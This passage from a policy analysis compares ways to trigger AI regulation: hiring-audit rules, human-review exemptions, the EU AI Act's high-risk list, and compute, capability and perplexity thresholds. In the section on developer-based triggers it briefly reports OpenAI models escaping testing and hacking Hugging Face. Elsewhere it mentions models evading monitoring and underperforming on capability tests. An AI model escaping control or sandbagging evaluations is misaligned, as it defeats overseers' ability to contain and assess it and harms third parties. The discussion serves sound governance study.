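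The published audits probably overrepresent favourable results. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only nine were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An unfavourable audit is useful evidence for anyone suing the employer for discrimination, so a lawyer may reasonably consider it less risky to ignore the city's rule.

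Enforcement did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline about hiring tools never reached it. It found one problem in 32 posted audits, and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same 32. Both reviews covered only audits that companies had chosen to post, so neither could catch an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These could help, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work can see how much weight the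 recruiter gives the score.

### Does a person in the loop lower the risk?

An exemption for human involvement makes sense if reviewers correct the software's mistakes. They often have information that the software lacks, such as a letter explaining a gap in employment, and an applicant can complain to them. How much this helps depends on two rates. If a system handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong, the number of wrong decisions after review is

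N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w]

where c is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and w is the share of right outputs that they wrongly change. Take 10,000 claims and an error rate of 5%, which means 500 mistakes without review. Attentive reviewers who correct 60% of the mistakes and spoil 2% of the right answers reduce the total to 390. Reviewers who nearly always agree, correcting 5% and spoiling none, leave 475. If the attentive reviewers spoil 4% of the right answers, the total rises to 580, which is worse than having no reviewers. These rates are invented, but a trigger that exempts a deployment because a person reviews its output treats all three offices alike.

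The main reason to expect a low c is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

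Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested the same thing in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. When there was no AI or its recommendations were neutral, participants picked candidates of different races at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. No real jobs were at stake, and a recruiter who has to work with the new hire may be more careful.

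*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, in which people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. So people may not be especially inclined to defer to software. But the exemption depends on whether reviewers overrule bad advice, whatever its source, and a reviewer who defers equally to software and experts provides little protection from either.

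In some deployments the reviewer doesn't see all of the system's mistakes. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 of 400 ranked CVs can reject a weak candidate whom the software placed too high, but however sceptical they are of the ranking, they won't find a strong candidate at number 250 without reading further down the list.

This trigger is also hard to apply before a system goes into use, when an overseer may want the assessment, because there are no records yet of how often staff defer to its output. Whether a system uses personal data, by contrast, is usually clear from its design. Deference can also grow as staff get used to the tool or their caseloads rise, even if the software stays the same. The employer's forecast of how independently its staff will decide is a weak basis for an exemption, especially when an exemption would save the employer the cost of an audit.

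The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May 2026, avoid the forecast. Under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system whose intended purpose is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, a position the law firm blog Data Protection Report (2026) summarizes as "NO human-in-the-loop exemption". The Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change what the system is for. A provider cannot escape the category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", although the person's role can help to show that a system does only a minor task and qualifies for the Act's filter. A provider also cannot escape by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because the draft treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system.

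Human oversight then becomes one of the requirements for a high-risk system. Colorado's new law similarly requires the person reviewing an unfavourable decision to be trained, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". These are sensible demands, and an overseer can check them against records once the system is running. The Commission's approach creates more false alarms, since a careful employer in the last row of the table above gets the same classification as one that lets the software reject people without human review. That seems acceptable, because an employer can't escape the rule by describing its recruiters as independent.

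### The four test deployments

Read literally, the GDPR's wording is the narrowest of the four and Colorado's is the widest, but the GDPR column below follows the CJEU's broader reading. The table applies only the wordings, without accounting for where each law applies or which organisations it binds.

| Deployment | "Based solely on" | "Materially influence" |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | Probably covered for applicants whose CVs nobody reads | Covered: it ranks people for jobs |
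| Bed forecaster | Not covered | Not covered |
| Benefits chatbot | Not covered if caseworkers really decide | Covered if the draft proposes an outcome |
| Coding agent | Not covered | Not covered |

The applicant ranker helps a recruiter choose among the people near the top of the list, as the employer might say. But it determines the outcome for applicants further down, and the SCHUFA ruling strengthens their argument that the ranking was itself a decision.

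The benefits chatbot is harder to classify. Colorado's law excludes tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. If a caseworker decides to refuse a claim and asks the chatbot to word the letter, that exclusion probably applies. If the caseworker pastes in the claim and the chatbot returns a reasoned refusal for signature, the output has influenced the decision. The same caseworker could use the chatbot both ways, and the office may have no record of which way it was used for a given claim. Under the GDPR's wording, what matters is whether the caseworker's signature reflects a judgement, and the best evidence would be how often caseworkers reject the draft.

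Neither wording covers the bed forecaster, because it makes no decision about an individual, even though a bad forecast leaves patients waiting. The coding agent is not covered for the same reason, although it is the most autonomous of the four and changes live systems without approval. If the software company made an engineer approve every command, the risk would fall, but the agent would still be outside both wordings.

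## Triggering on a list of sectors and uses: the EU AI Act's high-risk category

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that serve purposes it lists in advance. A listed system is normally high-risk whether or not it uses personal data and however closely people supervise it. The provider usually classifies the system once, before selling it, and that classification applies to every buyer. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants, for example, doesn't have to show how much weight its recruiters give the scores.

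The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. Certain deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they start using the system. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Once the template is final, these deployers will have to use it and send the results to the national authority that enforces the Act.

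Article 6 contains the test for high-risk status, and the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 explain it with examples. The draft was due in February, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since. In September its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still called them a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, puts the planned adoption at the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the CJEU can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

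### Software, products and safety

A system must first count as AI, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate ..." such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission notes that some automated decision systems do not meet this definition. A fixed points formula that officials write by hand to rank housing applicants probably falls outside the Act, although a bad formula can harm applicants as much as a bad model.

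The Act has two routes into the high-risk category. The first, Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The AI must be a safety component of such a product, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it before sale. Annex I lists the relevant laws, which cover toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, vehicles and many other products.

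A component can be a safety component because its purpose is safety or because its failure could be dangerous. The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that prevents injury by stopping an industrial robot when a person enters its cell. Software that tunes a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently has no safety purpose, but it still qualifies if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that sets the heating schedule by a family's habits does not qualify if the worst result of a fault is a cold house or a larger bill.

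In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the AI Act's definition, so that a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The preamble excludes systems that only assist users, optimise performance, automate tasks or add convenience. Legislators worried that the old wording could cover more systems than the risk justified. The change is smaller than it appears, because they did not change the failure test and the gas appliance would still qualify. The Commission's May draft had also read "safety function" this narrowly.

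The outside-check condition is more contested. EU product law has eight main assessment procedures, labelled A to H, and under procedure A the manufacturer does the checking itself. Some laws allow procedure A for certain products only if the manufacturer follows official standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The European Commission would count AI in these products as high-risk even when the manufacturer uses procedure A, reasoning that a company should not be able to change its risk class by picking a different procedure. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in its briefing *Artificial intelligence* (2026), calls this an expansive reading that brings in substantially more systems. The July amendment softens the effect by confirming that manufacturers who follow the standards may still do their own checks, so a toy can contain a high-risk AI system that no outside body has examined.

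This route saved legislators a lot of work because they could rely on existing product law, such as the law on lifts, instead of deciding how dangerous each product is. A dangerous use of AI outside the regulated products counts as high-risk only if the Act's second route covers it.

### The eight areas

Article 6(2) covers uses that Annex III lists under eight areas. The areas are broad, but only the specific uses under each one count:

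1. Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces.
2. Critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity.
3. Education, such as deciding who gets into a school or university.
4. Employment, such as recruiting and selecting staff.
5. Essential private and public services, such as scoring consumers for credit or judging who is eligible for benefits.
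6. Law enforcement, such as evaluating how reliable a piece of evidence is.
7. Migration, asylum and border control, such as helping to examine visa applications.
8. Justice and democracy, such as assisting judges or influencing how people vote.

In the European Commission's draft examples, small differences decide whether a system is on the high-risk list. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip is not on the list, but one that also compares the face with a criminal database is. A system that scores consumers for credit is on the list, but one that scores companies is not, even when the bank also checks the owner who guarantees the company's loan. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is outside the law enforcement area because it acts on its own behalf and not for the police, although the effect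 on a wrongly flagged client may be the same.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must judge whether the system is high-risk before it goes on sale or into use, so an authority does not have to wait for records of how customers use it. But a provider could try to avoid the trigger by changing how it describes its product. The European Commission tries to limit this by requiring any restrictions on use to be clear and consistent across all the provider's materials. Ruling out use in hiring in the terms of service would not keep a product out of the high-risk category if its advertisements show recruiters using it.

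### The filter and the profiling exception

Some systems on the list do only minor work, and Article 6(3) lets a provider take such a system out of the high-risk category if the system meets any one of four conditions. This filter applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover a safety component in a lift. The European Commission gives examples of systems that could meet each condition and describes what would rule a system out.

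| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school or university applications by the level applied for | Labels documents in a visa file as useful or less useful |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags errors or contradictions in the finished work | Replaces a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Compares completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, for quality control | Derives criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
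| Preparatory task | Gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines | Recommends an outcome in the case the official is handling |

A provider that meets one condition does not have to show separately that the system is safe. The draft accepts that "certain risks might remain". To compensate, it interprets the conditions narrowly and calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether the output materially influences the decision. Like the American laws' tests, this assessment concerns how much the software contributes, but it is easier to check. An inspector can see from a system's design whether it recommends an outcome, but would have to watch caseworkers to learn how often they follow the recommendation.

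The profiling exception limits the filter, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however minor its task. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or performance at work. The draft describes software that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. It could meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions, it is profiling them and the filter no longer applies. Customs software that uses a consignment's route, goods and payment method to estimate whether it breaks the rules is not profiling, because it evaluates goods rather than people.

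In hiring, credit and benefits, most useful AI tools evaluate somebody, so the exception probably means the filter exempts little there beyond tools for filing, searching and formatting. Legislators used personal data here as a second trigger within the list of sectors and uses. This makes the filter harder to abuse, because it is fairly easy to tell from a system's design whether it evaluates individuals. The provider still decides for itself whether the filter applies, but it must write down its reasons before the system goes on sale or into use and enter the system in an EU database.

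### The list applied to the four test deployments

| Deployment | Safety part of a regulated product? | Use listed in Annex III? | Filter available? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | No | Yes, employment | No | High-risk |
| Bed forecaster | Probably not | No | Not needed | Not high-risk |
| Benefits chatbot | No | The office's use is, the provider's stated purpose may not be | Only for minor tasks | Disputed |
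| Coding agent | Usually not | Usually not | Not needed | Usually not high-risk |

The applicant ranker fails the filter for two reasons. Ranking candidates is a value judgement, which goes beyond a procedural task, and predicting how well somebody would do a job is profiling. The list works best in cases like this, because the provider can classify the software in a few minutes and every employer that buys it can rely on the result.

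EU medical device law covers software with a medical purpose, and the bed forecaster's work is closer to administration. Annex III's infrastructure entries cover digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not hospitals. Its entries on essential services cover emergency calls, health insurance and eligibility for benefits, and the forecaster handles none of these. The privacy and decision triggers missed the forecaster for other reasons, while the list misses it because nobody included its use.

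The benefits chatbot shows the weakness of relying on intended purpose, because judging eligibility for essential benefits is on the list but the provider never mentioned benefits. Under the draft, a product marketed for everything may count as intended for high-risk uses too, and a deployer that changes a product's purpose can take on the provider's duties. If the benefits use does count as intended, whether the filter exempts it depends on what the caseworker asks for. Polishing the wording of a decision the caseworker has already made could be exempt as improving finished work, but proposing a refusal could not. Assessing a claimant's finances would be profiling.

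The coding agent falls outside the high-risk category unless the systems it changes are sensitive. If a customer runs an electricity network and the agent works on the software that keeps the network safe, the critical infrastructure entry might apply. Agents appear in the European Union's July amendment, in a new set of codes for the outside bodies that assess AI systems. Those codes only show which kinds of technology a body is qualified to examine, and do not make a system high-risk.

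### When the duties start

Legislators originally planned to start the duties on Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 and those on AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In it, legislators attribute the delay to missing technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up authorities. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

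The amendment moves machinery law to the part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and it requires the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements for AI into machinery law in time for 2 August 2028.

The Act also exempts systems on the market before the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterward. The European Union's amendment clarifies that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy in November 2027 can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This would include software built for benefits offices but not an applicant ranker sold only to private employers.

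This adds a date to the list of triggers, and the date has nothing to do with risk. Two employers could use equally flawed rankers, but one would be exempt because its provider started selling a month earlier. The exemption may shrink quickly because AI products change often, but providers have a reason to describe each change as minor.

### How many systems the list catches

Before the Act became law, the Commission forecast in its 2021 impact assessment that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Later studies have found higher shares, though none measured quite the same thing.

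In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, assessed 106 AI systems. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share of the sample could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study used a draft of the Act from before legislators had settled the final text of the filter. The filter and the Commission's examples would probably move some of the unclear systems into the low-risk group.

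The appliedAI Institute later looked at 628 German startups. It could not classify 69 of them and put 25.4% of the other 559, about 142 companies, in the high-risk category. The share for the full group would be between 23% and 34%, depending on how many of the unclassified startups were high-risk. Startups are a poor guide to AI use in general, though. Few of them sell spam filters or spelling checkers, and they are more likely to sell AI for hiring, medicine or lending, where customers will pay for something new.

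The forecast and the studies may differ largely because they counted different things. The forecast covers all AI applications, including many trivial ones that researchers tend to leave out when they collect interesting systems or companies. None of the three figures counts deployments. An applicant ranker is one system in the appliedAI sample, but thousands of employers may use it. Nobody can settle the question until the duties apply and the registers fill up, and even then the registers will hold only what providers choose to declare.

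The uncertainty matters more than the average for anyone planning the work. Of 1,000 systems, the Commission's forecast implies that 50 to 150 would be high-risk, while the appliedAI result implies 180 to 580. An authority staffed for 150 systems could face nearly four times the work it had planned for.

Schnitzer and colleagues followed 78 practitioners who classify AI systems at one company. In the final phase, 21 of the 67 participants had trouble with particular questions. One company cannot represent all others, and a company that lets researchers in probably takes the subject more seriously than most. Small firms without legal staff may find classification harder.

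### A closed list or a general principle

Annex III is a closed list, so a use that is not on it is not high-risk by that route, however dangerous it turns out to be. The European Commission defends this as a way to keep the rules targeted and spare most systems, even in the eight areas it covers, from needless burdens. The main advantage is that a provider can quickly rule out this route. The maker of a spam filter, for example, can read the eight headings and see that none fits. The list also has the same effect in every member state, unlike the GDPR's national lists.

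The studies weaken the claim that a list gives providers certainty, but they don't refute it. The list settles typical cases in each category with little effort, but providers need help with borderline ones. The Commission's draft chapter on Annex III runs to more than 140 pages, and it draws some distinctions that a provider would be unlikely to guess from the law, such as the one between scoring a consumer's credit and checking the owner of a company that wants a loan.

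Gaps in the list are the larger problem. Any list reflects what its drafters were worried about when they wrote it, and this one began as a 2021 proposal, before AI agents that change live systems were an ordinary product. The drafters could easily have imagined the bed forecaster in 2021, but hospital logistics had no obvious victims to press for its inclusion.

The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year, and Article 7 lets it add uses by a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers given by legislators. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission could add a new kind of staff monitoring this way, but hospital logistics and coding agents probably do not fit any of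 the eight areas, so legislators would have to amend the Act itself to cover them.

The Act can be amended quickly. The Commission proposed the 2026 changes in November 2025, and legislators signed them the following July. The changes postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, a ban that was not in the Commission's proposal. They added nothing to Annex III. Both the postponement and the ban followed loud complaints, from companies about the cost of compliance and from the public about "nudification" apps. When a use outside the list does harm that few people notice, there is no such pressure to add it, so the most important gaps in the list may be the slowest to close.

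A rule-maker can avoid such gaps by defining high risk in general terms. The Australian government consulted on such a definition in September 2024, as part of a proposal for mandatory safeguards. Organisations would have judged each use against principles covering possible harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, harm to groups and to the wider economy and society, and how severe and widespread the harm could be. Under that test, the bed forecaster could reasonably count as high-risk, because its mistakes can harm patients' health. The coding agent might too, if enough customers depend on the systems it can break.

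A principle covers this case only if somebody at the hospital thinks of it. An analyst with a list knows which uses to look for, but one applying a principle has to imagine how an ordinary planning tool could hurt people, which is hard for the analysts who built it. A principle also gives a company more room to argue, because "severe" and "widespread" have no fixed values. Gasiola and colleagues' warning about risk hacking applies more strongly when the company chooses how to measure harm as well as how to describe its product.

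A principle also creates more work than a list, because most providers can stop after reading a list's headings, while a principle requires every organisation to make a judgement about every deployment. If an authority wants to check those judgements later, each one needs a written record. This is close to screening everything, with organisations doing the screening themselves and using no common form.

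The GDPR's high-risk test is a principle, and lawmakers and regulators added named cases, national lists and the Working Party's criteria to make it usable. The AI Act's drafters began with a list and then needed a principle, material influence on a decision, to stop the list from catching trivial tools. Regulation needs both methods, but it is easier to prove that someone wrongly excluded a system under a list, because an inspector can point to the entry that covers it. Under a principle, a hospital could reply that it had considered the risk to patients and thought it small, and the inspector would have to redo the assessment to prove otherwise.

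## Triggering on computing power or capability

The AI Act also has a trigger that does not depend on how AI is used. Besides AI systems, the Act regulates general-purpose AI models, the trained networks on which companies build chatbots, agents and other products. Its strictest requirements for models apply to those trained with the most computation. California's law on advanced AI has a similar threshold, and some developers set their own thresholds based on what a model can do in tests. The reasoning is that a more powerful model can do more harm, for instance by helping somebody make a weapon or break into a network.

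These triggers select models, or the companies that train them, rather than deployments. They can therefore miss a benefits system run by a model below every threshold and include a spelling corrector that uses a model above them all.

### Thresholds for training computation

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. This takes a vast number of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers, called floating-point operations. The EU and California each set two thresholds.

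| Line | Condition | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 operations, and the model generates language, images or video | Documentation and transparency duties |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations | The provider notifies the Commission, then assesses and reduces the risks |
| California, frontier developer | The company has trained, or begun training, a model with over 10^26 operations | A short transparency report |
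| California, large frontier developer | The same, plus yearly revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and a report on each released model |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarizes the Commission guidelines that set the lowest threshold. An earlier working paper had set it at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the final version covers fewer small models. The threshold is only indicative. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes a passage excluding models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech.

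The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 computation threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters. The threshold therefore mostly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make its case first.

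California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes as well as for the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning trains a model on tasks it attempts, using a scoring program's grades as rewards. The law's revenue test includes affiliated companies, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. An analysis for the California Assembly notes that the law sets no standard for the documents it requires. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

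### Estimating the computation

Most language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For these models, a common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training run. Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more.

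Suppose a developer plans a model that uses 150 billion parameters per token and trains it on 10 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's upper threshold. The developer then adds 2 × 10^24 operations of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

The developer can check the estimate against its hardware. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 35% of that speed for 30 days, they perform about 9.1 × 10^24 operations. The two methods agree closely here because the numbers are invented. In practice, the largest errors come from deciding what to count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model had a trillion parameters in total, an analyst who mistakenly counted them all would get 6 ×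 10^25 operations, nearly seven times the correct number. If the developer counted only half of the later training, the total would fall to exactly 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold.

Despite these problems, few triggers are as easy to apply in advance as computing power. Developers reserve chips long before a large run, and the EU requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. They must also submit their estimate of the computing power and explain their method, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

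### Thresholds for tested capability

Computing power is a proxy for capability, which developers can also test directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which a developer names dangerous capabilities in advance and explains how test results will affect decisions about development and release. To test whether a model could help with a biological weapon, for example, a developer might ask novices to simulate some of the main steps, with and without the model. If 10% succeed without it and 30% with it, the model has tripled the success rate, and the developer has to decide whether that crosses its threshold.

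A capability test measures something much closer to the harm than a count of computing operations does. It is also slow and expensive, and the developer can't run it until there is a model to test. The developer usually chooses the test, sets the threshold and interprets the result, so this is still self-classification, though a more scientific form of it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks but lets them set the thresholds.

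Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI describes how this happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU results.

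Failing an easy test of a dangerous skill is good evidence that a model is below the threshold, but passing shows little, so the developer then needs a harder test. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers justify releases partly by using tests to put an upper bound on risk, and argues that tests able to do this are running out. It suggests measuring models on unsolved problems instead. Those would last longer, but a model that fails to solve an open problem in mathematics could still be very good at breaking into computers.

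### Has the proxy held up?

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended computation thresholds as a first filter, because computation correlates with capability, developers can measure it early and outsiders can check it. They did not want computation alone to determine a developer's duties. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds were likely to fail.

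California still enacted SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois have since joined it in regulating the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Most of the newer technical evidence, however, supports Hooker's position.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the training computation needed for a given ability fell to a third every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in just over two years. A fixed computing threshold would then miss new models as capable as the ones that worried its drafters.

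Some of the best models may already fall under California's threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used no more than 10^26 operations, and often far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post by backslashN, says this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold. If any of them does, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer, but a company that trained only the models under the threshold would not.

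Some gains in capability come after training, when people use the model. Suppose a coding agent has a 20% chance of fixing a given bug on each independent attempt. If it can run a test that recognizes a working fix, its chance of success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, with no additional training computation. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can also improve its results without more training. A deployer can often allow more attempts or more reasoning by changing a setting, and a regulator who looks only at the training run won't notice.

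Developers can also distill a model by training a small one on the outputs of a large one. By the formula above, training a small model that uses 10 billion parameters per token on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^23 operations, about a seventeenth of the EU's upper line, though the model may inherit much of the larger one's skill. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating smaller variants of a general-purpose model as general-purpose, but the presumption of systemic risk still depends on the computation.

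Heim and Koessler's more modest claim has held up better, since a computation threshold can still pick out the largest training runs, and the EU's rule lets the Commission consider factors other than computation. The threshold is least reliable for the models most deployers use, which are cheap, widely available and nearly as good as last year's best.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed measuring how well a model learned instead of how much computation it used. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. After the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The average loss over n tokens is

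L = −(1/n) × Σ log p

and perplexity is e^L, if the logarithm is natural. Lower is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which is L itself: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 predicted text about as well as somebody choosing among 2.7 equally likely options at each step, and the newer model among 2.1.

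On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, included limits of this kind in a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would let developers pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, argues that this amounts to "saying there are no limits". Whether that is fair depends on who judges the safeguards. If each company judges its own, the limits will restrict cautious companies most, because less cautious ones will be quicker to decide that their safeguards are adequate.

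Perplexity does solve one problem with counting operations. If a developer trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who prefers perplexity to plain computation for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but listed three drawbacks.

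One problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

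Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic reports that it uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

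The GPT-4.5 example is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measure the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that become less useful over time, and a developer can lower its score on a capability test by putting less effort into getting a high one.

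### Triggers based on the developer

A law can avoid choosing how to measure models by attaching duties to companies. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses no computation threshold and covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

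The main argument for this approach is that some dangers arise before a model is released. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A rule that applied only from release would have come too late. Companies also replace models every few months, while their spending and staff change more slowly, so an overseer can keep a short list of developers up to date. And some useful measures exist only for a whole company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

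Money is a crude proxy, though. Better training methods weaken spending thresholds as well as computation thresholds, because they let a small company build a capable model for less money. Legislators can lower the amounts, but then the rules also cover companies with ordinary products.

Selecting the right company also achieves little if the law imposes the wrong duties. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), although OpenAI almost certainly met both of the law's tests. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*), but better definitions alone would not have brought the hack under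 the law.

### The four test deployments

| Deployment | Likely model | Over 10^25 operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant ranker | A small ranking model or a large general one | Depends on the supplier |
| Bed forecaster | A small statistical model | No |
| Benefits chatbot | A large general-purpose model | Probably |
| Coding agent | A large general-purpose model | Probably |

The threshold has little to do with the harm an applicant ranker can cause. Two suppliers could sell equally biased rankers, one built on a small model and one on a large one. The smaller one might even be harder to correct, because its maker has less money and fewer experts.

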